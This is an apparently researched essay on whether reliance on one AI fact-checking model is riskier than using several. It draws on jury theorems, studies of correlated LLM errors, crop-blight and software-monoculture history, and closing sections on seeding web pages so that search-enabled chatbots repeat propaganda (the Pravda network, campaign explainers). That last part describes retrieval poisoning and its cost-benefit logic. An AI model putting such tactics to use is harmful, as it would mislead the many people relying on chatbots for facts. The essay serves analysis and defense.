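The argument for letting everyone use the best model is strong. Over 1,000 claims, each user gets about 100 wrong answers in case A and about 150 in case B. Someone deciding which medicine to take gains nothing from a stranger getting a different answer. A single model is also easier to audit, and everyone benefits when its developer fixes a fault.

No individual has a reason to choose a less accurate model for the sake of variety, so if variety benefits the public, people's own choices will tend to produce too little of it. Like the banks, each user can make a sensible choice that adds to everyone's risk.

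The break-even point is the error rate at which the single model does as much harm on average as the nine models. Suppose a claim does no harm when it misleads nobody and harm *H* when it misleads everyone. The single model does harm *H* on every claim it gets wrong, so its average harm is its error rate times *H*. For the nine models, we multiply the harm at each possible misled share by how often that share occurs, then add up the results to get their average harm. Dividing that average by *H* gives the break-even error rate.

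| How harm grows | Accuracy one model needs to match nine independent models | Accuracy one model needs to match nine overlapping models |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the misled share | 85% | 85% |
| With the square of the misled share | 96.3% | 91.9% |
| Only when a majority is misled | 99.4% | 87% |

In the middle row, harm quadruples when the misled share doubles, so average harm depends on the average of the squared share. That average equals the variance of the share plus the square of its mean. For the nine overlapping models, this is 0.058 + 0.0225, or about 0.081. A single model with an error rate of 8.1 percent would do the same average harm.

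The single model in case A is right 90 percent of the time, so it does less harm than the nine models when harm simply adds up. In the other two rows, it does more harm than nine independent models. Whether it does more harm than overlapping models depends on the kind of harm, because overlapping models often divide users but tend to mislead most of them together when their common source is wrong.

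Many harms have both parts. Let *L* be the harm done person by person if a false claim misleads everyone, and let *T* be the extra harm if it misleads a majority. The average harm is 0.10*L* + 0.10*T* for the single model and 0.15*L* + 0.0056*T* for nine independent models. The nine models are therefore better, despite being less accurate, when *T* is more than about 0.53 times *L*. For the overlapping models, the average harm is 0.15*L* + 0.13*T*, so the single model is better whatever the size of *T*.

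All this assumes that the default model is the most accurate one available, but a platform may choose its own model for business reasons. On questions about voting, for example, Grok did much worse than GPT-5.5. Users who all rely on the weaker model get more wrong answers on average and get them on the same questions, so there is no gain in accuracy to offset the shared errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

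The idea that separate mistakes cancel out goes back to a 1785 result by the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). A group votes between two answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

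Independent votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted toward the truth. In a few tosses the wrong side may come up more often, but over thousands the share of correct ones settles close to the coin's bias. If 10,001 independent voters are each right only 51 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all copy a model that is right 90 percent of the time, far fewer of them are wrong on average, but their majority is right only 90 percent of the time because it can't be more reliable than the model.

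Independence can fail even when voters never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points to common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a noisy courtroom. If a lying witness fools one juror, that witness has probably fooled others too. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, list common causes for AI models: overlapping training data, biases from alignment training and the influence of similar prompts.

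The theorem still holds when votes are slightly dependent. Karge gives a condition under which the majority still becomes reliable as the group grows. Voters who are right 85 percent of the time must follow the opinion leader on fewer than 41 percent of questions, which means a correlation below 0.17. At a correlation of 0.39, the guarantee no longer holds. In the hidden-source example, adding more models would raise the chance of a wrong majority from 13 percent toward 15 percent, because the majority would match the common source more and more often.

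If we look only at cases where the common causes are the same, such as claims backed by an equally convincing fake video, the voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But some evidence fools most people, and in those cases each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The theorem then works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If nine independent models each have a 40 percent chance of spotting a certain type of fake, a majority of them will spot it only 27 percent of the time.

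Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of Condorcet's jury theorem with more realistic assumptions, under which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that having an opinion leader doesn't by itself settle whether votes are independent. The popularity of one source is therefore a reason to suspect that people who rely on it make the same errors, but researchers still have to measure how often they do.

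Condorcet's theorem describes a vote, but each user in case B asks only one model. Someone who asked all nine independent models and followed the majority would be right 99.4 percent of the time, much more often than the users of the single model. They would need the time and interest to do this, though. They would also see the models disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often at least two advisers end up on each side. In case B that happens on 40 percent of claims.

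Disagreement can be a useful warning, and a user who consults only one model never gets that warning. But disagreement can also make people doubt an answer that is almost certainly right. In one of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, but the user sees a split on about 61 percent of questions.

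Agreement among models is reassuring only if their errors are independent. When all nine independent models in case B agree, they are wrong about once in six million times. In the hidden-source example, a unanimous verdict looks the same to the user but is wrong about 1 percent of the time.

### Does the hiring result carry over?

A monoculture is a system that relies on one variety, program or model, so all its parts share the same weakness. Warnings about monoculture usually concern a sudden shock, such as a new crop disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that, in a model of hiring, a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average without any such shock, even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

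Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Ana is worth 10 to a firm, Ben is worth 2 and Cal is worth nothing. Each firm has a ranked list, which is either in the right order (Ana, Ben, Cal) or exactly reversed. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can get its list from its own recruiter, who is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter, or from an algorithm that is right 88 percent of the time but gives both firms the same list.

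With separate recruiters, both lists are right 64 percent of the time, and the firms hire Ana and Ben, worth 12 in total. One list is right and the other wrong 32 percent of the time, and they hire Ana and Cal, worth 10. Both lists are wrong 4 percent of the time, and they hire Cal and Ben, worth 2. The average total is 10.96. With the algorithm, the firms hire Ana and Ben 88 percent of the time and Cal and Ben 12 percent of the time, for an average of 10.80. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but each one keeps both firms from hiring Ana.

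Each firm still gains by using the algorithm. If its rival has a recruiter, switching raises the firm's average from 5.48 to 6.01. If its rival already has the algorithm, the firm averages 5.40 by switching and 5.21 by keeping its recruiter. So both firms switch, and each averages 5.40 instead of 5.48. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, a result from traffic planning in which a new road can slow everyone down.

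Their theorem has two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better on average than that list's second choice. The other condition is that a firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally use, even though their hires would be better in total if neither did.

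The conditions do not always hold. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard ranking model, firms do equally well with a shared algorithm or independent ones of equal accuracy. In another of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. The loss can also be small. It was about 4 percent in an example with two firms and three candidates, and in one with three firms, each firm's result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm removes the loss, which in the example with Ana happens once the algorithm is right about 90 percent of the time.

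The loss arises because the firms compete for the same people. Once one firm has hired Ana, the other needs a good second choice, and a second opinion helps to find one. Users checking facts don't compete in this way. If two users ask whether a video is real, one getting the right answer doesn't make it harder for the other to get it. On average, 1.6 of the two will be right if they use separate advisers who are right 80 percent of the time, and 1.76 will be right if they share a model that is right 88 percent of the time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a more accurate shared fact-checker would make people's beliefs less accurate on average.

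Another concern about monoculture applies better here. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the chance that every model fails the same person, such as a loan applicant whom every bank wrongly rejects. The applicant needs only one bank to approve the loan, and a witness with genuine footage of a crime may need only one newsroom to take it seriously. If every newsroom relies on the single model from case A, wrong verdicts shut the witness out on 10 percent of claims. Nine independent models would all be wrong on about four claims in 100 million. Even with the overlapping errors of the hidden-source example, all nine would be wrong on only about 0.5 percent of claims.

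Cohen and colleagues also show that developers cannot always fix such failures by training several models on the same data. This can help when a mistake depends on chance in the training process, but it does little when the data contain nothing about the case, because all the models lack the same information.

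## Would several different models catch each other's mistakes?

Different models catch some of each other's mistakes, but far fewer than they would if their errors were unrelated. On tests with known answers, models from competing companies tend to fail on the same questions. Grok and Perplexity often disagree about posts on X, but models can disagree often and still share many errors.

### The same questions and the same wrong answers

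Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. On the leaderboard of the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average on Helm and 42 percent on Hugging Face. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent and 13 percent.

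When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. The study's regression for Helm puts the rate at about 60 percent for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

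These figures matter most for open questions, such as where someone filmed a video. If two models name different wrong places, the user can at least see that there is a mistake. A true-or-false verdict has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The relevant figure for these verdicts is how often both models are wrong about the same claim.

Kohli measured how often nine models made the same mistakes and found that together they carried as much information as about 2.2 independent models. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. Each model was wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, all nine would be expected to be wrong together on fewer than one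 of the 1,000 pairs. They were all wrong on 51, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer.

People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 on the same sets. This comparison favors people, though, because the study treated their most common answer as correct, even if most of them had misread a sentence in the same way.

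### A vote against the best model

When models' mistakes overlap this much, a majority vote gains little. Kohli's nine models were right on 72.0 percent of the pairs when they voted, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. In a simulation, a vote of nine independent models with the same error rates was right about 94 percent of the time. The real models' vote did 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points worse than the best model on two other sets of sentence questions and on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Giving the more accurate models more weight barely changed the results.

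A majority vote also did worse than the best single model on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

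At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time. The figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer the questions but that no voting rule can extract it.

The best model is also a demanding standard, because a user would have to know in advance which one it was. Kohli's models averaged 67.5 percent, 4.5 points below the vote. The Colombian vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and it beat the average model by almost ten points. A vote could therefore help users quite a lot if their platform has built in a mediocre model, though users who already have the best model would do worse with it.

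Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had given the same ones. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. Wack and Warren used a Perplexity model to check Grok's verdicts and found high agreement, which may overstate Grok's accuracy for the same reason.

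### Where the overlap comes from

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests three causes: the big models learn from much of the same public web, their developers refine them with similar kinds of human feedback, and they all use the same basic design, the transformer.

The evidence fits industry-wide causes of shared errors better than causes specific to one company. In Kohli's test, the two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. OpenAI's two models had a correlation of 0.44. On Hugging Face, where more is known about how the models were built, sharing a base architecture made the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more likely, and sharing a developer made it 6.6 points more likely. Both effects are small compared with the 42 percent average.

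Models trained in similar ways may make similar mistakes. In about half of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, they reported a contradiction where most people saw none. A fact-checking model with this tendency would be too quick to call posts false, and a second model with the same tendency would tend to agree. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

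Some questions are hard, or impossible to answer with the information given. Of the 51 pairs, 36 came from the third of the set on which the human annotators disagreed most. Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions asked about a government resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that the models' training data probably didn't cover, and one had a misprint in an answer option. Breaking news is like the questions with missing documents, because every model lacks the same facts in the first hour after an attack.

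None of these tests allowed web search, so they can't show what happens when models read the same pages. Two models will both be right if they find the same careful fact-check, but probably both wrong if they find the same false report. Search doesn't reliably stop models from making the same mistakes about new claims. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight, an AI-generated picture of the cabin window circulated online, and most of the models that Full Fact asked said it was real.

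### Is it monoculture, or are some questions just hard?

How much of the overlap in models' errors counts as monoculture depends on how much overlap independent models would have. Suppose two models are each right on 75 percent of questions. If every question is equally hard and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 6.25 percent. Now suppose each model is right on 95 percent of the easier half of the questions and 55 percent of the harder half. If their errors are independent within each half, both will be wrong on 10.25 percent of all questions, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.21, even though neither model has influenced the other and they share no particular flaw.

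Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the Helm and Hugging Face data using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the original study.) Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models seemed to agree slightly less than expected.

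However, the method infers how hard each question is from the models' answers. If every model has learned the same falsehood, they will all miss the question about it, the method will label the question as hard, and the shared error won't show up in the results. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this problem. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors looked almost unrelated, but the same models' errors looked clearly correlated after they added other companies' models to the data, because the wider group gave a better idea of which questions were hard in general. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible set of hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement.

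They conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face, where models cluster by family and developer in a way that difficulty doesn't explain. They reach no conclusion about HELM, because its models may be too alike to allow a useful comparison.

Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, which the models' shared errors can't distort. Difficulty explained about 7 percent of the gap between the real vote and the simulated independent one in the main test, and no more than about a third in any version. It therefore probably doesn't explain most of the overlap in the models' errors, although this measure would miss questions that are easy for people but hard for every model.

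The choice of task matters too. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four prompt wordings. They found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person. Rewording the prompt was enough to produce some variety from a single model. Kim and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had picked at random. Random picking is an odd standard here, though, because all the employers had the same job description, and 20 excellent recruiters would also have agreed that some applicants were unsuitable.

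If two models both accept a fake video, the user is misled whether the cause is shared training or a very good fake, but the cause affects what would help. A model trained on different material might catch an error that comes from shared training. When the evidence is missing or misleading, users need better evidence more than they need another model.

### Have people picked up the models' errors?

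If people absorb the models' mistakes, asking other people also becomes a weaker check. Spiro looked for this among users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions that were already settled. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

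The correlation of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Their errors are measured against the same outcome, so anything unpredictable about the event pushes them in the same direction. If two people forecast coin tosses by each independently picking 30 or 70 percent at random, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research and not from these questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

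To see whether the bias had spread, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts before and after the launch. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but they also moved toward the actual outcomes. Once Spiro accounted for that, the models had no statistically significant effect.

This is weak evidence that people are safe from the models' errors. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The "after" forecasts could date from as early as February 2023, when people had had ChatGPT for two months and none of the three models in the study had been released. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were more accurate than any model's.

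Spiro also found tentative evidence that, before ChatGPT existed, the crowd's errors already followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors. For example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by about 25 points. Spiro infers that the models picked up human biases from their training text. The comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions, possibly by chance. If the inference is right, an AI model will be least useful for catching the mistakes people make most often.

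### Why Grok and Perplexity still disagree

Two models can disagree often even when their errors overlap. If each is right on 85 percent of true-or-false claims, and their errors have Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both are right on 77 percent of claims and both are wrong on 7 percent. They disagree on the other 16 percent. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 26 percent and both be wrong on 2 percent. When Renault and colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity on X, one bot said true and the other false in 13.6 percent of cases, so their disagreements don't show that they err independently.

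Models often rate the same claim differently, but much of that disagreement comes from how they use the rating scale. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) compared five models with web search, including Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, on 997 claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company that Jordanov runs. Each model rated every claim as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. The models disagreed on 63 percent of claims, mostly between neighboring labels such as "true" and "mostly true". On 23 percent of claims, two models were at least two steps apart, and on 3 percent one chose "true" and another "false".

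Grok and the Perplexity model gave the same label 53 percent of the time. Grok rated 59 percent of the claims "true" and 14 percent "mostly true", while Perplexity's model rated 32 percent "true" and 28 percent "mostly true". Because these rates differ so much, the two could have matched on at most about two-thirds of the claims, even if they had ranked all 997 in the same order from most to least accurate. So most of their disagreement was about where one label ends and the next begins.

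The five models disagreed mostly about claims that were partly true. All five agreed about half the time when a majority chose "true" or "false", but on roughly one claim in 13 when the majority chose one of the three middle labels. Unlike exam questions, which have a single correct answer, many posts mix a real event with a misleading detail, and professional fact-checkers often disagree about those posts too.

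The five models in this study contradicted each other outright less often than the two bots on X did, perhaps partly because of the way people ask. Lenz rewrites each submission as one clear statement, whereas two bots on X can pick different claims from the same post and may also find different pages.

Some of the disagreement may come from individual bots contradicting themselves. In DFRLab's study, 31 percent of Grok's early replies about the airport video accepted it as real, so two of those replies picked at random would have conflicted about 43 percent of the time. That was an extreme case, but researchers would have to put each post to each bot several times to separate this inconsistency from differences between bots.

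### What a second opinion is worth

In the example with two models that are each right 85 percent of the time, the second model disagrees with about half of the first one's mistakes, so a user who asks both gets a warning about errors that would otherwise have passed unnoticed. The user also gets an equal number of false alarms, in which the first model was right and the second was wrong. Since the two are equally accurate, the user can't tell from a disagreement which one to believe and should look at the evidence.

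When the two models agree, they are right 91 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent if their errors were independent. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 percent of the time, but when at least one model dissented, the majority answer was right only 63.1 percent of the time. Dissent therefore helped identify answers that were more likely to be wrong, even though the majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model.

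A single model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for comparing several models. Jordanov and colleagues asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 10, and 76 percent of the answers got a 9 or a 10, including many on claims the models disagreed about. But a warning shown for every disagreement would appear on 63 percent of claims and soon lose its effect. Showing it only when two models' verdicts are at least two steps apart would cut that to 23 percent.

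A platform could also combine several models to produce one answer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a paper about shared decision systems, points out that one system can reproduce whatever several separate ones would do. In its hiring simulations, employers who shared a system built from many algorithms did slightly better than employers who each used a different algorithm, and both did better than employers who shared a single ordinary one. The benefit came from having more independent estimates, but a group of AI models provides fewer of these than the number of models suggests. A combined verdict would also hide any disagreement between the models unless the platform displayed it. To find such disagreement now, an X user has to tag a second bot or open another assistant, then compare the sources behind the two answers.

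## Is one widely used model an easier target for outsiders?

A government, company or political campaign can try to mislead a model by publishing web pages or posts in the hope that the model will find and repeat them. Outsiders gain more by misleading a model that more people rely on, so a popular model is a more attractive target. But it is not always an easier one, because its owner can spend more on defending it and can fix it for every user at once. Plant scientists and computer security specialists have debated similar trade-offs for decades.

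### The corn blight of 1970

Companies that produce hybrid corn seed must stop one of the two parent lines from pollinating itself. Workers used to pull off that line's tassels by hand. In the 1960s seed companies widely adopted Texas male-sterile corn, which made this work unnecessary because it produces no usable pollen. The trait comes from the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90 percent of US corn had Texas cytoplasm.

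When breeders adopted this cytoplasm, they did not know it made corn highly susceptible to race T, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. According to *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017), race T first appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969, and the epidemic that followed destroyed 15 percent of the crop, at a cost of $1 billion.

The corn hybrids varied genetically because breeders used many inbred lines, but their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform", according to a warning that the plant scientist Art Hooker wrote in the spring of 1970, quoted in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. A farmer could therefore plant several hybrids and still lose them all to one fungus. Chatbots can have a similar hidden weakness, since models from competing companies may all find the same misleading page.

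*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the usual view that breeders made a catastrophic mistake. It describes the epidemic, which lasted only one year, as an unlucky result of a useful advance. Uniformity didn't create race T, but it let race T infect almost any cornfield its spores reached. Even so, farmers lost far less than the 85 to 90 percent of the crop that was susceptible, so a shared weakness doesn't necessarily harm everyone who has it.

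### Mixing varieties of rice

In 1998 Youyong Zhu and colleagues began testing whether growing different varieties of rice together could slow a fungal disease called rice blast on farms in Yunnan, in southwest China. Farmers grew glutinous rice, which is very susceptible to blast, among hybrid rice that generally resists it. FWi's *Mixed strains can boost yields* reports that blast on the glutinous rice was 94 percent less severe than in fields with a single variety, and that the glutinous rice yielded 89 percent more. According to a summary on the farming site ECHOcommunity, farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the two-year experiment. The method spread from 3,300 hectares in 1999 to more than 200,000 in 2002, according to *Feet of clay* (2007).

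A later field study, *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting*, found a smaller benefit. Blast affected 22 percent of the susceptible rice when it grew alone and 9 percent when it grew in a mixture. It affected about 7 percent of the more resistant variety either way.

Crop mixtures may slow disease partly through distance. *Mix and manage*, a study of wheat, explains that susceptible plants stand farther apart in a mixture and that spores thin out quickly as they travel. Adaptation may also play a part. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that in the Yunnan fields, strains adapted to one type of rice did less well on the other.

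For AI models, adaptation matters more than distance. A planted page doesn't have to spread from model to model, because any model with web search can find it directly. Using different models helps only if a page that misleads one fails to mislead another. Distance could still matter a little, because people may not repeat a rumor that their model rejects. The rice trial can't show how large that effect would be. The trial's success also depended on choosing the right varieties, as some combinations the researchers identified did not control blast.

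### When does an attack pay?

Suppose a million people ask about a claim, a propagandist would pay 10 cents for each person misled, and making pages that mislead a model costs $30,000. If everyone asks the same model, misleading it is worth $100,000, so the attack is profitable. If people split equally among five models and each model requires different pages, misleading one is worth only $20,000, so the propagandist has no reason to try. But if the same pages mislead all five, the attack is again worth $100,000, and having several models doesn't deter it.

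Now suppose that AI companies have a total of $80,000 to spend on defense, and that each dollar a company spends adds a dollar to the cost of misleading its model. A single company can spend all of it, while five companies splitting it equally have $16,000 each. In the last row of the table, the models share a weakness, so a method that gets past one company's defenses gets past all of them.

| | With no defense | With $80,000 of defense in total |
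|---|---|---|
| One model | $30,000 to gain $100,000 | $110,000 to gain $100,000 |
| Five models that require different pages | $30,000 to gain $20,000 | $46,000 to gain $20,000 |
| Five models that the same pages mislead | $30,000 to gain $100,000 | $46,000 to gain $100,000 |

One well-defended model is therefore safer than five poorly defended ones with the same weakness. Five models with different weaknesses are safer still, but only while attacks are expensive. If attacking each undefended model required a different set of pages, but each set cost only $5,000, the propagandist would attack all five. AI has probably lowered this cost, since propagandists now use it to write articles.

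### The argument over Windows

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists made the best-known case against monoculture in computing. At the time, 94 percent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States were Microsoft Windows. They compared this to planting a single crop. They cited Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) that spread fast because nearly all the computers they reached had the same flaws. Spare computers with the same flaws don't help against such an attack. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government.

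The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case, published the report. The association said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange of views, Geer wrote that Microsoft's near-monopoly on desktop computers drew nearly all attacks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 94 percent of computers run Windows, an attacker who picks computers at random will also mostly hit Windows.

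Geer and colleagues treated unique, valuable targets, such as an airport's flight control system, as a separate problem. They thought a society could protect these by concentrating people and money on them. A default model is more like such a target than like millions of home computers, because one company runs it and can guard it. But unlike a flight control system, a model with web search takes in information that strangers publish.

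Critics of diversity mostly objected to its cost. Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that an airline doesn't buy many types of aircraft to protect itself against a design fault in one of them, because standardizing saves money on maintenance. An analyst named Gartenberg argues in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that a business with several operating systems takes on the security problems of all of them.

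Although he had co-written *CyberInsecurity*, Schneier came to share several of these doubts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, settings and antivirus software. He also thought that two systems were little better than one, since real protection in nature comes from hundreds of varieties. A mixed network also gives attackers more ways in, so it may be wiser to rely on one system and guard it well.

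The worry about giving attackers extra ways in applies less to chatbots. An intruder who breaks into one computer on a company's network can often move on to others, but someone who misleads Perplexity gains no control over Grok and reaches only Perplexity's users. The worry would apply if a platform used several models and published a verdict whenever any one of them endorsed a claim. Schneier's doubt about small numbers is more relevant to AI models, because their errors overlap so much.

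Guarding one system well also has dangers. Many organizations protect their computers with Falcon, a product of the security company CrowdStrike. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty Falcon update that crashed Windows computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company had relied on tests from that March, and that the update was live for only 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was much greater than that percentage suggests, because hospitals and airlines were among those affected.

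This was an accident, not an attack, but the update crashed computers quickly because it went out through the system CrowdStrike uses to protect all its customers quickly. Withdrawing the update did not repair machines that had already crashed, and according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), it took until July 29 for about 99 percent of its Windows sensors to be online again. A bad change to a default model would be easier to reverse, because the model runs on its owner's servers and users have nothing to repair.

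### Programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

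Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of the cases.

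Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the expected number would have been about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Students at both universities made the shared faults, so one university's teaching did not cause them, and neither did an unclear specification. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do when the angle formed at one of the points is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

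Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Variety did help in the experiment. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a majority vote of them all would have been right on every test. But the tests were random and produced a joint failure about once in 800 cases, whereas an attacker who knows of a shared fault can trigger it every time. For the same reason, how often chatbots agree on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how they would handle a page written to mislead them all.

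### Planting pages for a model to find

Outsiders can try to influence the text a model is trained on or the pages it finds when it searches. Influencing search is faster, because a new page can affect answers as soon as the model retrieves it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, regularly tests how often chatbots repeat such claims. The Decoder reports that ten leading chatbots repeated them 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Over that year, as the chatbots gained live web search, the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. Part of the increase in repeated claims came from answering more questions, but the rate among answered questions also rose, from about 26 percent to 35 percent.

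Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a Moscow-based operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard says the network aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly. The number of articles shows how easy this is to try, but not how well it works. Imitating trusted sources may be more effective than publishing in volume. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to look like them.

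A propagandist can pick a subject that few reliable pages cover, rather than try to outnumber the BBC on a major story. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

Open, honest publishing can have a similar effect. Miyazaki and Hall found that when AI models gave voting advice in Japan, five models from three companies all tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although there were other left-leaning parties. They trace this to the party's unusually open website, at a time when major news outlets were blocking AI companies' access. If they are right, one accessible source influenced five models in the same direction without anyone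 having to target them separately.

American campaigns received similar advice before the 2026 midterms. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of AI-generated answers. The answers mostly cited news coverage, but the strongest references were explainers, some from news outlets and some from partisan sources such as party platforms and campaign websites. The study recommended that campaigns publish clearer material on specific issues to influence chatbots' answers. This is ordinary persuasion, and a campaign's website is a good source for what its candidate promises. The danger is that a model may repeat a campaign's claim without attributing it.

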